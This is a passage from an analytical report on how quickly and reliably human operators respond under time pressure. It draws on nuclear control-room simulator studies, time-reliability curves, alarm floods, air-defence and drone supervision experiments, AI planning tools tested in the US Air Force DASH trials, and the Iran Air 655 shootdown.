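- The clock stopped at the first action, and the fault might need many more.
- The teams mostly had four members, where two or three usually run a reactor, and whoever acted first stopped the clock. If each of four people has an even chance of beating a certain time, the chance that at least one of them does is 94 percent.
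- Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Eight teams reacted to the feedwater control failure before its alarm sounded, within about eight seconds.

The feedwater control failure also shows that a fast response time can hide a failure to keep control. For eight of the 23 teams that faced it, the water level rose too high before they could deal with the faulty controller, and the reactor shut down automatically. One of these teams has a recorded response time of 23 seconds, but the action timed was a correct response to the shutdown, part of the routine that follows one, and came too late to prevent it.

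Beare and colleagues also counted how often teams left out a control movement that the written procedure required. They found 33 omissions in 614 opportunities, or 5.4 percent, roughly ten times the general rate in the standard handbook of the time. The rate was 3.1 percent for teams from the company whose control room the simulator copied and 10.4 percent for those from the second company, while the third company's three teams omitted nothing. Some of the omissions were minor housekeeping, and a forgotten step with four movements counted as four errors. But the count excludes wrong actions, because the researchers had no practical way to list everything a team might do wrong.

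Faster teams made slightly fewer omissions than slower ones, although the difference could easily be due to chance. A speed-accuracy trade-off would produce the opposite, but this comparison is between different people, and a skilled team can be both quicker and more careful. Across faults, however, quicker responses went with more omissions. Teams omitted 9 to 10 percent of the required movements after three of the faults they answered within seconds, and about 3 to 7 percent after the faults they answered more slowly. Beare and colleagues suggest that operators worked from memory when they had to be quick and used the written procedure when they had longer. This is a guess, because the researchers kept no record of when anyone opened the procedure and had only eight faults to compare.

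### Time-reliability curves

A time-reliability curve turns response times into probabilities of failure. It gives, for each number of minutes after an event, the probability that the crew still hasn't diagnosed it. The best-known one comes from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC. The handbook's method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. For a single abnormal event, it gives these values:

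| Minutes since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | close to 1 | |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 300 |

On the handbook's curve, every further 10 minutes between 10 and 30 minutes cuts the probability of failure to a tenth, so a designer who allows 30 minutes can claim on paper that the operator is very reliable. But Jung and Lee (2019) report in *Simulator-based Time Reliability Curve for HRA of Digitalized Main Control Room* that the curve was based on expert judgement, with some guidance from simulator data gathered by General Physics and Oak Ridge, the organisations behind the boiling-water-reactor tests. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*,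 Bell and Swain (1983) acknowledge that most of the handbook's error rates come from similar tasks outside the nuclear industry, that its uncertainty ranges are subjective, and that there was little information on errors of interpretation or decision.

Jung and Lee built a new curve from simulator records, because nobody knew whether a handbook for rooms full of dials and switches would hold for a room full of computer screens. Twelve crews at a Korean plant with a fully digital control room went through eight scenarios with 18 abnormal events and emergencies, which gave 125 diagnosis times. To draw the curve, Jung and Lee sorted the times from shortest to longest and took the probability of exceeding the i-th of n times as

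P = 1 − i/(n + 1)

Up to 10 minutes, the new curve gives a higher probability of failure than the handbook's central estimate, though still within the handbook's uncertainty range. After that, the two are almost the same.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the handbook's curve at long delays, because simulator tests of this size can only check it at short ones. With 125 recorded times, the lowest probability the formula can give is 1 in 126, for the slowest diagnosis. Checking the handbook's 1 in 1,000 at 30 minutes would take about a thousand recorded diagnoses, and checking its 1 in 10,000 at an hour would take about ten thousand.

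Pooling the records also hides a difference between the two kinds of event. Crews took an average of 4.6 minutes to diagnose abnormal events and 9.1 minutes to diagnose emergencies, with a standard deviation of just under 3 minutes in both cases. If the emergency times follow a lognormal curve, about a third of crews would still be diagnosing the event after 10 minutes, compared with one in ten in the handbook. About 0.4 percent would still be doing so after 20 minutes, compared with the handbook's 1 percent. Jung and Lee attribute the steadier pace in emergencies to the formal procedures that crews follow after a reactor shuts down. Crews have to work through a fixed series of checks, so they can't be very quick but are less likely to take much longer than other crews.

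These times help in judging whether to replace the 30-minute assumption. The standard allows 5 minutes to diagnose a moderate-frequency event. Under the same lognormal assumption, about a third of the abnormal events in the Korean simulator would have taken longer than that. The 30-minute assumption is generous by comparison, but 7 minutes for the whole response looks too short for a crew that reads its procedures.

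Extra time also helps a crew less once it has settled on the wrong diagnosis. *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Jung, 2024) analysed 105 simulator runs of five kinds of emergency. Average diagnosis times ranged from 320 seconds for a total loss of feedwater to 625 seconds for an excessive steam demand, a fault in which the plant loses steam too fast. In 11 runs the crew chose the wrong diagnosis, and in four others the diagnosis came so late that the instructor stepped in or stopped the exercise. All 15 of these runs were among the 84 that covered the three kinds of emergency with complex scenarios. The other 21 runs had simple and obvious symptoms.

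Jung warns against reading these 15 cases as failed diagnoses, because the training sessions had time limits and the instructors intervened. Even so, wrong diagnoses outnumbered late ones by almost three to one. A time-reliability curve, like the lognormal formula, assumes that every crew eventually reaches the correct diagnosis, so it fits the late crews much better than the crews that were wrong.

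### Simulator databases

The NRC developed its current method, IDHEAS-ECA, partly for situations that older methods didn't cover, such as accidents during a shutdown, external hazards and the use of portable emergency equipment. Analysts still rely heavily on experience to estimate how much time a crew needs. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes how six specialists met online for two and a half hours to share good practice in estimating time required and time available.

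For the probability of error there is now much more evidence, because the United States and South Korea each collect records from routine simulator training. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, explain how analysts use the two databases. In the American one, SACADA, training staff divide each fault into the things a crew should do. For a ruptured tube in a steam generator with a valve stuck open, there are 14 of these, from reporting the alarm to stopping the emergency injection of water. The plant's own staff then judge whether the crew did each one satisfactorily and describe the circumstances, such as the workload. To estimate how likely a crew is to fail in an accident, an analyst picks out the actions that are critical, finds the failure rate for similar actions in similar circumstances, and combines them:

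P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With five critical actions that each fail once in 100 attempts, the crew fails about 4.9 percent of the time.

Records from similar circumstances are hard to find. In *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database*, Azarm, Kim and colleagues analysed one set of SACADA data with 25,784 records. But Kim and colleagues put the number of possible combinations of circumstances at between 60,000 and 3 million, depending on whether the crew is detecting, understanding, deciding or acting. Most combinations therefore have no records, and analysts have to decide which others are similar enough to use instead. Some use statistical tests and others use their own judgement. The choice can change the estimate, so it still depends partly on expert opinion despite the large number of records.

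In the Korean database, HuREX, specialists go through video and computer logs and mark each small task as a success or failure. The data from one type of digital control room fill about 45,000 rows. Reviewing the records takes more work than asking plant staff, but it lets outside specialists judge every crew in the same way. The results apply directly only to plants with the same procedures and displays, so analysts have to allow for differences when using them elsewhere.

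In both databases, the probability of error depends on the kind of task and the conditions in which the crew performs it. Time matters less than it does in THERP. This fits the simulator evidence, in which crews made most of their errors when the symptoms were confusing.

### Alarm floods

In most of the boiling-water-reactor tests, a single alarm pointed fairly clearly to the fault, but operators of refineries and chemical plants often get so many alarms that they can't pick out the one that matters. Adding an alarm to a computerised control system costs almost nothing, so engineers tend to add them freely, and one fault can set off dozens.

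Two guidance documents give figures for how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates up to ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, defines an alarm flood as beginning when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

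If ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator has an average of one minute for each. If every alarm needs a control movement and the operator takes the 45 seconds that the N660 draft allowed for making and checking one, 15 seconds remain to read the alarm, understand it and decide what to do. An operator can manage this if the alarms are simple and come one at a time. When they arrive in a burst, the last one waits several minutes before anyone looks at it. The operator's response time to that alarm may be many times longer than in a test with a single fault, even if he works just as fast.

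On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the hours that followed, a valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons backed up, overfilled a vessel in the flare system and broke an outlet pipe. About 20 tonnes escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is 25 times the threshold for an alarm flood under ISA-18.2. At 45 seconds per alarm, they would have needed more than an hour and a half to deal with them all, even if they had split the work evenly.

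Nobody could have worked through the alarms in those 11 minutes, but the operators had had hours before that. The display misled them about the position of a valve, and they had no good overview of the plant that might have shown them where the liquid was collecting. An analyst would have found plenty of time available when measuring from the first disturbance, but very little when measuring from the alarms that warned of the overfilled vessel, which came among many others.

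### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island also had a misleading display and a flood of alarms, but they had more than two hours. The relief valve stuck open at about four in the morning. A lamp on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. As water and steam escaped through the valve, the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They had been trained to worry about overfilling the pressuriser, so they concluded that the reactor had too much water. Within five minutes they had cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant.

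The operators kept to their explanation for the next two hours, although the falling pressure and other readings conflicted with it. The leak continued for about two hours and twenty minutes, until they closed a backup valve in the same pipe at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift. By then the core had suffered severe damage.

The THERP curve puts the chance that a crew still lacks a correct diagnosis after an hour at about 1 in 10,000. A single accident can't prove that figure wrong, and analysts can use the handbook to adjust it for bad displays and poor training. But the chance of success keeps growing with time, as the curve assumes, only if the crew keeps looking for an explanation. The operators at Three Mile Island had already settled on a wrong one, and the extra time helped mainly because it allowed someone who didn't share it to arrive.

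After the accident, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures. The old ones, like those used in the 1982 tests, required a crew to recognise the event before choosing a procedure. The new ones start from symptoms such as falling pressure or water level, so a crew can keep the core cool before knowing what has gone wrong. In the Korean plant that Jung studied, crews still try to identify the event, but if they can't, they switch to a procedure for restoring the plant's basic safety functions. The NRC closed its 1978 question in 2000, citing these procedures, better training, simulators that match each plant and a safety study of every plant. It set no new requirement to automate and no new minimum time for an operator to act.

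## Measuring operators of air-defence and weapon-control systems

The NRC could time licensed operators in a copy of their own control room and publish the results. Armed forces usually keep their crews' response times secret, because an enemy could use them to plan an attack. The published measurements come mostly from simplified simulators, in which students, junior officers or civilian pilots stood in for trained crews. They cover missed targets and wrong identifications more than how long a person takes to approve or stop a shot.

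### What a Patriot crew does

A Patriot battery fights from an engagement control station with a crew of three. One person handles communications, and the other two, the tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, supervise the computer. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators for the US Army and observed crews in training. The two supervisors watch radar tracks, equipment faults and incoming orders. They can adjust the system's settings, change its operating mode, and reload, turn or switch launchers. They can also intervene in a firing decision. The officer's main job is to protect friendly aircraft, which requires knowing what a track is before the system fires on it.

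The computer usually reaches an answer before the operator does. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes how Patriot identified aircraft in the 1980s. The computer gave a weight to each piece of evidence, such as an aircraft's speed, its altitude, its reply to a coded radio challenge and whether it had crossed a restricted area. It then combined the weights and labelled the aircraft friendly, hostile or unknown. The officer could change the weights or override the label, but Chinnis and colleagues thought he was unlikely to in most cases. An operator facing ballistic missiles can also switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode, after which he can only veto the computer's decisions. Hawley and colleagues describe this switch as trading control to the computer.

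Drzymala and colleagues asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by difficulty in putting critical information together, at 5.6. Fixing on a single piece of information averaged 4.8, and soldiers said that it delayed other responses. Automation bias ranked second from last, at 3.0. Most of the soldiers believed that their training had dealt with it, although the crews' technical specialists were more worried. These rankings are opinions, and are especially weak evidence about automation bias because a person affected by it is unlikely to notice the computer's mistakes.

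On deployment, Patriot operators typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a stretch, and they seldom practise such long watches beforehand. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, warned that supervising a computer could slow every stage of a response. An operator with little to do may be slow to notice a fault and decide how to respond. If his skills have faded, he may be unable to enter the right commands in time. Hawley proposed testing these effects on a simulator but reported no measurements.

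### Identifying aircraft under light and heavy load

In the 1980s, crews of the US Army's older air-defence missile system, Hawk, identified nearly all aircraft themselves, while the computer in the newer system, Patriot, did nearly all the identification for its crews. The Army planned to make Hawk more like Patriot, and Chinnis and colleagues tested whether a level of automation between the two might work better. They recruited 24 people locally, through schools, universities and noticeboards, and had each of them identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile in three two-hour sessions.

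Each aircraft took about a minute to come within range. Under light load, six were on the screen at once and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. Under heavy load, there were 15 on the screen and a new one appeared every 4 seconds. Participants still had about a minute to deal with any one aircraft, but to keep up they could spend an average of only 4 seconds on each.

The computer used four cues, each of which pointed to the right answer 60 percent of the time. A fifth cue, the aircraft's position on the screen, was right 76 percent of the time, and the computer ignored it. The participants had to learn its value from experience, with immediate feedback on every aircraft. Chinnis and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work:

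- **Manual:** the person identified every aircraft.
- **Override:** the computer labelled every aircraft, and the person could reverse any label.
- **Screening:** the computer labelled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed, and left the rest to the person, who could also reverse its labels.

The main results cover aircraft whose four cues split two against two. The computer could only guess at these, and the best policy for a person was to follow the fifth cue. Someone who follows it for a share p of these aircraft, and goes against it for the rest, should be right for a share

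0.76p + 0.24(1 − p)

The table gives p, as Chinnis and colleagues measured it, and the accuracy that follows from the formula.

| Division of work | Followed the best cue, light load | Followed the best cue, heavy load | Expected accuracy, light load | Expected accuracy, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Override | 72% | 65% | 61% | 58% |
| Screening | 72% | 71% | 62% | 61% |
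| Computer alone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under light load, the differences between the three arrangements that included a person could easily be due to chance. Under heavy load, people did clearly better with screening than when they identified everything themselves. Screening's advantage over override was less certain, since chance alone would produce a difference that large 7 percent of the time.

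Screening may have held up because the computer referred aircraft to the person at nearly the same pace as under light load. Four cues that are each right 60 percent of the time will split evenly for 6 × 0.6² × 0.4², or about 35 percent, of aircraft. With a new aircraft every 4 seconds, the computer therefore referred one about every 12 seconds. The override arrangement had just as many doubtful aircraft, but the person had to find them among 15 that the computer had already labelled.

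Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on the evenly split cases, which left out the aircraft on which the computer did well. Over all aircraft, the computer alone would be right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for someone who made perfect use of all five cues. The person's advantage came entirely from a cue that the experimenters had withheld from the computer, so a supervisor with only the same information as the computer may have little to add. Chinnis and colleagues report how accuracy falls as aircraft arrive faster, but not how long each decision took.

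### One operator supervising four aircraft

An operator of several drones has to divide his attention in a similar way, with the added difficulty that each drone may require a different action. For *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, a study for Boeing, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Ten were students and nine were US Air Force officers or officer cadets (some were both). The drones flew themselves between 19 targets in half an hour. At each target there was a 10-second window to arm the weapon and a further 20 seconds to fire it.

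The researchers assigned three people to each of four levels of automation. At the manual level, the operator got a text timetable and gave every command to arm and fire. The passive level replaced the text with a coloured timeline. The active level added warnings of busy periods and suggestions about which attacks to delay. At the "super active" level, the computer gave the operator up to 30 seconds' notice, then armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action. Each person did one session with seven changes of plan and another with 13.

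Mitchell and colleagues recorded how long drones spent waiting for the operator, or doing something useless or harmful because the operator had not intervened. They broke this time down by cause. The figures are averages over all 24 sessions, each lasting 1,800 seconds.

| Why a drone was waiting | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was dealing with it | 82 | 58 |
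| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 | 43 |
| The operator had not noticed that it needed attention | 264 | 240 |
| Any of these, counting overlaps once | 346 | 238 |

At least one drone was waiting for about a fifth of the average session, and for almost half of the worst one. Most of the waiting occurred because operators failed to notice that a drone was waiting, so faster decisions or quicker controls would have saved relatively little time. When the plan changed 13 times instead of seven, the share of waiting caused by failures to notice rose from 63 to 72 percent, and the share caused by queues rose from 5 to 11 percent.

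These totals aren't response times, and they don't apply to real drones. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time while the operators thought at their normal speed, so a real mission would give them more time between targets. The totals also include fixed penalties of 30 seconds for each missed target and 45 seconds for each missed inspection of the damage. "Had not noticed" was a residual category for any delay in which the operator was not working on the drone and did not turn to it promptly after finishing with another.

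The misses are easier to interpret. Adding up the results for individual targets gives 14 misses in 228 opportunities (6 percent) in the calmer sessions and 60 in 228 (26 percent) in the busier ones. Nine of the 14 misses in the calmer sessions were at the same target. Operators also attacked targets after receiving a message, with an audible alert, to spare them. They did this once in the calmer sessions and seven times in the busier ones. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the calmer session and three in the busier one, so the rates were roughly 4 and 19 percent.

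Mitchell and colleagues report in their summary that more of these wrongful attacks occurred at the super active level, where the operator had only a veto. But they found no statistically significant difference between the four levels, and the manual level also did badly. Three people at each level were far too few to settle whether giving operators only a veto is more dangerous than having them give each command. The measures did not include the time taken to veto, so the experiment can't show whether 30 seconds was enough.

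The super active level, where the computer did the arming and firing, had the least waiting. But its operators were as slow as those at the manual level to answer questions a commander texted them during the mission. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had to work harder to keep track of events because they were not carrying out the attacks themselves. Operators at the active level did worst in the busy sessions. They spent so long trying to rearrange the schedule around the busy periods the computer had flagged that they neglected drones that needed immediate attention.

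### Partial and full automation

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared approval with full automation more directly. Twelve pilots, who averaged 1,183 hours of flying experience, steered a simulated aircraft along a set path while watching five lights and four gauges for faults. They also had to find and attack about one ground target a minute. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon. Each of these trials lasted six minutes.

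Pilots corrected a faulty light or gauge in an average of 3.28 seconds under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock takes this as some support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. The support is weak, because he timed responses to the lights and gauges, and the paper gives no times for releasing a weapon. His test statistic, from 12 pilots, implies that the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about one second. Neither average differed significantly from the average in trials where pilots did everything by hand.

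The pilots also steered more accurately under full automation than under partial automation, so removing their control of the weapon seems to have helped with one task and slowed them at another. Part of the slowing may come from the experiment's design, because under full automation the pilots had to keep count of the targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Hancock had told them he would ask for the number.

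In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target. Under full automation, the pilots' counts reflected this error on all but one occasion. That is a good result, but these pilots were fresh and knew a question was coming.

### Counter-drone operators and simultaneous alerts

In many high-risk cases, operators who protect airports, prisons and military bases from small drones have only a few tens of seconds to detect a drone, classify it, alert others and respond, according to *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026). They have to tell drones from birds and ordinary aircraft using radar, radio signals and cameras that may disagree, and they may have to do this with dozens of other tracks on the screen.

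In most European Union countries, civilian organisations may get permission to detect drones, but only the military or specialised police may jam them or bring them down. Measuring an airport operator's response only until the operator reports the drone therefore underestimates the time needed to stop it, because the police must still answer, decide and act.

Doroftei and colleagues propose measuring three intervals:

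- from the alert to the operator's acknowledgement of it
- from the selection of a track to a camera view of the object
- from the alert to a confirmed judgement that the object is a threat or harmless

The last of these matters most for comparison with the time available. An operator can press a key to acknowledge an alert within a second or two without understanding it. Doroftei and colleagues, drawing on trials of working counter-drone systems, report that operators verified alerts sooner when one action turned a camera towards the track and when the evidence appeared in one place. They don't give the measured times, and they kept their account general to protect participants' confidentiality.

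They also recommend grouping alerts that concern the same track and holding back rapid repeats. Suppose an operator checks alerts one at a time, has 30 seconds and needs 8 for each alert (both figures are assumptions). If five alerts arrive together, he needs 40 seconds and runs out of time during the fourth. If three of the five concern the same drone and the display combines them, he has three objects to check and finishes in 24 seconds.

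Grouping alerts makes no difference if each one comes from a different drone. The display then has to put the most dangerous drones first, and the computer's ranking determines which ones the operator looks at first and which he never gets to. The screening arrangement that Chinnis and colleagues tested relied on the computer in the same way, and it worked well because the computer could reliably identify uncertain cases.

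### Producing options and checking them

Computers can now also propose what to do about a target, much faster than people can. In 2025 the US Air Force tested such tools in Las Vegas in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Industry teams and a military team built the software, and serving battle managers worked through simulated problems with and without it.

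The second experiment, DASH 2, was about choosing a weapon for each target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Seventy percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and one correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

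The third experiment, DASH 3, dealt with fuller plans, covering routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting aircraft. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, gives these results:

| | Time to produce options | Usable options | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 19 minutes | 48% | not given |
| Software | under 1 minute | 97% for the best tools | not given |

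The comparison is between typical human performance and the best of the software. Henley doesn't give the number of people, the spread of their times, or results for the weaker tools. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, said the software saved up to 90 percent of the time, which would reduce 19 minutes to about two, so the published figures don't quite agree. But even at two minutes, the software would produce plans much faster than the people did.

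Neither account gives the time a person needs to check an option before acting on it. In DASH 2, the 6,000 solutions came to about 300 for each problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem and nearly 17 hours for everything the tool produced in an hour. But the person doesn't have to check them all. If 70 percent are valid and the faults are unrelated, someone who checks options one at a time will find a valid one after an average of 1.4 attempts.

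The time to reach a decision therefore depends on how many options the person examines:

total time = time to produce the options + number checked × time to check each one

Suppose that a planner in DASH 3 needs two minutes to check a plan, and that the software takes one minute to produce a set of them. If he checks one plan and accepts it, he is finished in three minutes. If he compares nine before choosing, he takes 19 minutes, as long as people needed to produce plans by hand. (They would have to check theirs as well, and with only 48 percent usable they would have more to reject.)

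Some plans also needed more work. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The "under 1 minute" figure excludes the time an operator spends completing such a plan. As the software improves, skipping the check becomes more tempting, and a planner who sees one bad plan in 33 gets little practice at recognising them. A test would also have to time the checking and completing of plans to show how much of the time saving remains.

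### Times, spread and errors

All the times in the table are means, typical values or upper limits from simulations. None of these sources gives a median or 95th percentile, and most give no measure of spread. An analyst therefore can't use them to estimate the kind of lognormal curve that fitted reactor crews' response times, or how often a Patriot operator would exceed 15 seconds. The longest experimental sessions of known length lasted two hours, while shifts on deployment last 12 hours or more.

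| Task | People and setting | Time | Spread | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying aircraft with conflicting cues (Chinnis and colleagues) | 24 local recruits, no air-defence experience required; simulator | Response times not reported; a new aircraft every 4 or 11 seconds | Standard deviation of 10 to 15 percentage points in how often people followed the best cue | 37% to 44% expected to be wrong in the manual arrangement; 24% was the lowest possible |
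| Supervising four drones (Mitchell and colleagues) | 12 people, mostly students and junior officers; simulator at four times real speed | Mean of 346 seconds of waiting in a half-hour session | Standard deviation 238 seconds; range 31 to 890 | 6% of targets missed in calmer sessions, 26% in busier ones; eight wrongful attacks |
| Correcting a light or gauge, partial automation (Hancock) | 12 pilots; simulator | Mean of 3.28 seconds | Not reported | Almost none |
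| Correcting a light or gauge, full automation (Hancock) | The same 12 pilots | Mean of 3.81 seconds | Not reported | Almost none |
| Planning by hand, DASH 3 (Henley) | Serving US, Canadian and British operators, number not given; simulated scenario | About 19 minutes | Not reported | 52% of options unusable |
| Planning by software, DASH 3 (Henley) | Software from seven teams; simulated scenario | Under 1 minute, without checking | Not reported | 3% of options unusable for the best tools |
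| Verifying a drone alert (Doroftei and colleagues) | Trials of working systems, number of operators not given | Not reported; a few tens of seconds available for the whole response | Not reported | Not reported |
| Supervising Patriot (Drzymala and colleagues) | 29 serving soldiers; interviews and observation | Not reported; armed forces usually keep operational times secret | Not reported | Not reported |

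## Allowing for errors under crisis time pressure

The people in these simulators knew that nobody was about to attack them, so an analyst has to adjust the results to predict how a crew will perform in a real crisis. The size of the adjustment depends on how much of the error in a crisis comes from lack of time. This is hard to measure because experiments can isolate the effect of a deadline but leave out the danger, and inquiries into real shootdowns have to separate the lack of time from everything else that went wrong.

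### Experiments with deadlines

In 2001 the psychologist Keith Payne published two experiments on simple threat classification. Students glimpsed a Black or a white face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and pressed a key to say which object it was. In one experiment they had no tight deadline and made few mistakes. In the other they had half a second to respond and made many more, mistaking tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. Payne estimated the influence of the picture and of the stereotype separately, and found that the deadline made students rely less on the picture but left the stereotype's influence about the same.

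Time pressure can change how people make decisions. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose between gambles. With 25 seconds for each choice, people mainly worked faster, but with 15 seconds they also ignored some of the information and switched to simpler methods.

An air-defence operator who expects an attack should be open to the same effect as Keith Payne's students. Signal detection theory gives an idea of its size. Suppose an operator believes that the odds are k to 1 that an unknown aircraft is hostile, and sets his criterion to make as few errors as possible. The probability that he calls a friendly aircraft hostile is then

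P = Φ(ln k / d′ − d′/2)

where d′ is his sensitivity, which grows with the square root of the time he spends looking. The table assumes that d′ is 2 after one unit of time.

| Time spent looking | Friendly called hostile, even odds | Friendly called hostile, odds of 4 to 1 | Hostile missed, odds of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 81% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 38% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Expecting an attack does little harm when the operator has plenty of time. When he has very little, he calls four out of five friendly aircraft hostile, which is close to ignoring his instruments. This would be a reasonable policy if four in five unknown aircraft really were hostile, but it is disastrous if nearly all of them are airliners. The table also shows that the harm done by a short deadline depends on what the operator expects to see, so nobody can give a single figure for the share of errors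 due to time pressure.

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after one of its cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and ran it through the 1990s. Researchers asked naval officers to assess ambiguous aircraft in simulated combat information centres, the rooms from which a warship's crew fights. They designed displays that set out the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, and trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported in 1999 that teams with this kind of training did better than others in simulated air defence, including under high stress. But the programme mostly created stress by adding contacts and ambiguity, and concentrated on remedies. It didn't produce a curve relating error rate to the seconds available.

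### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai with about 290 people on board. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the seven minutes after takeoff from the tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system. Times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

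| Time | Distance | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Detected the aircraft and labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a possible F-14 fighter; continued radio warnings |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 ft | Captain held fire as it passed 20 miles |
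| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reported, late in this minute, that it was losing height |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Captain turned the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | First missile hit |

Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, put the time Rogers actually had to decide at under a minute. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles were less effective at short range and an attacker might have carried missiles with a range of 13 miles. At 380 knots the airliner covered 6.3 miles a minute, so waiting while it closed from 20 miles to 10 gave him about another minute and a half.

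The inquiry shows that Aegis had not identified the aircraft as civilian, although writers disagree about this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The radar operators couldn't judge the size of a contact either. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III transponder code, which both civilian and military aircraft can send. These readings were consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that it was one. Crew members supplied the labels. Standing orders required them to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies, and the F-14 label came from one operator's reading of a separate device.

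That device briefly showed a military code that US forces associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator rechecked and got only the Mode III code, but the label stayed. The crew had an airline timetable, but the flight was running late and matched no scheduled departure. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

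The reports of falling altitude came in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Rogers decided to fire. They were wrong, and the operators' own consoles showed the correct figures. The big screens in front of Rogers didn't show altitude. His air-defence adviser had a console that showed the true figure, but passed on the false report without looking at it. The officer who first reported the falling altitude may have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Some of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

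The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the effect of these mistakes. Crowe thought that neither the F-14 label nor the altitude report was likely to have changed the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on a ship in battle. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Crowe first said publicly that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

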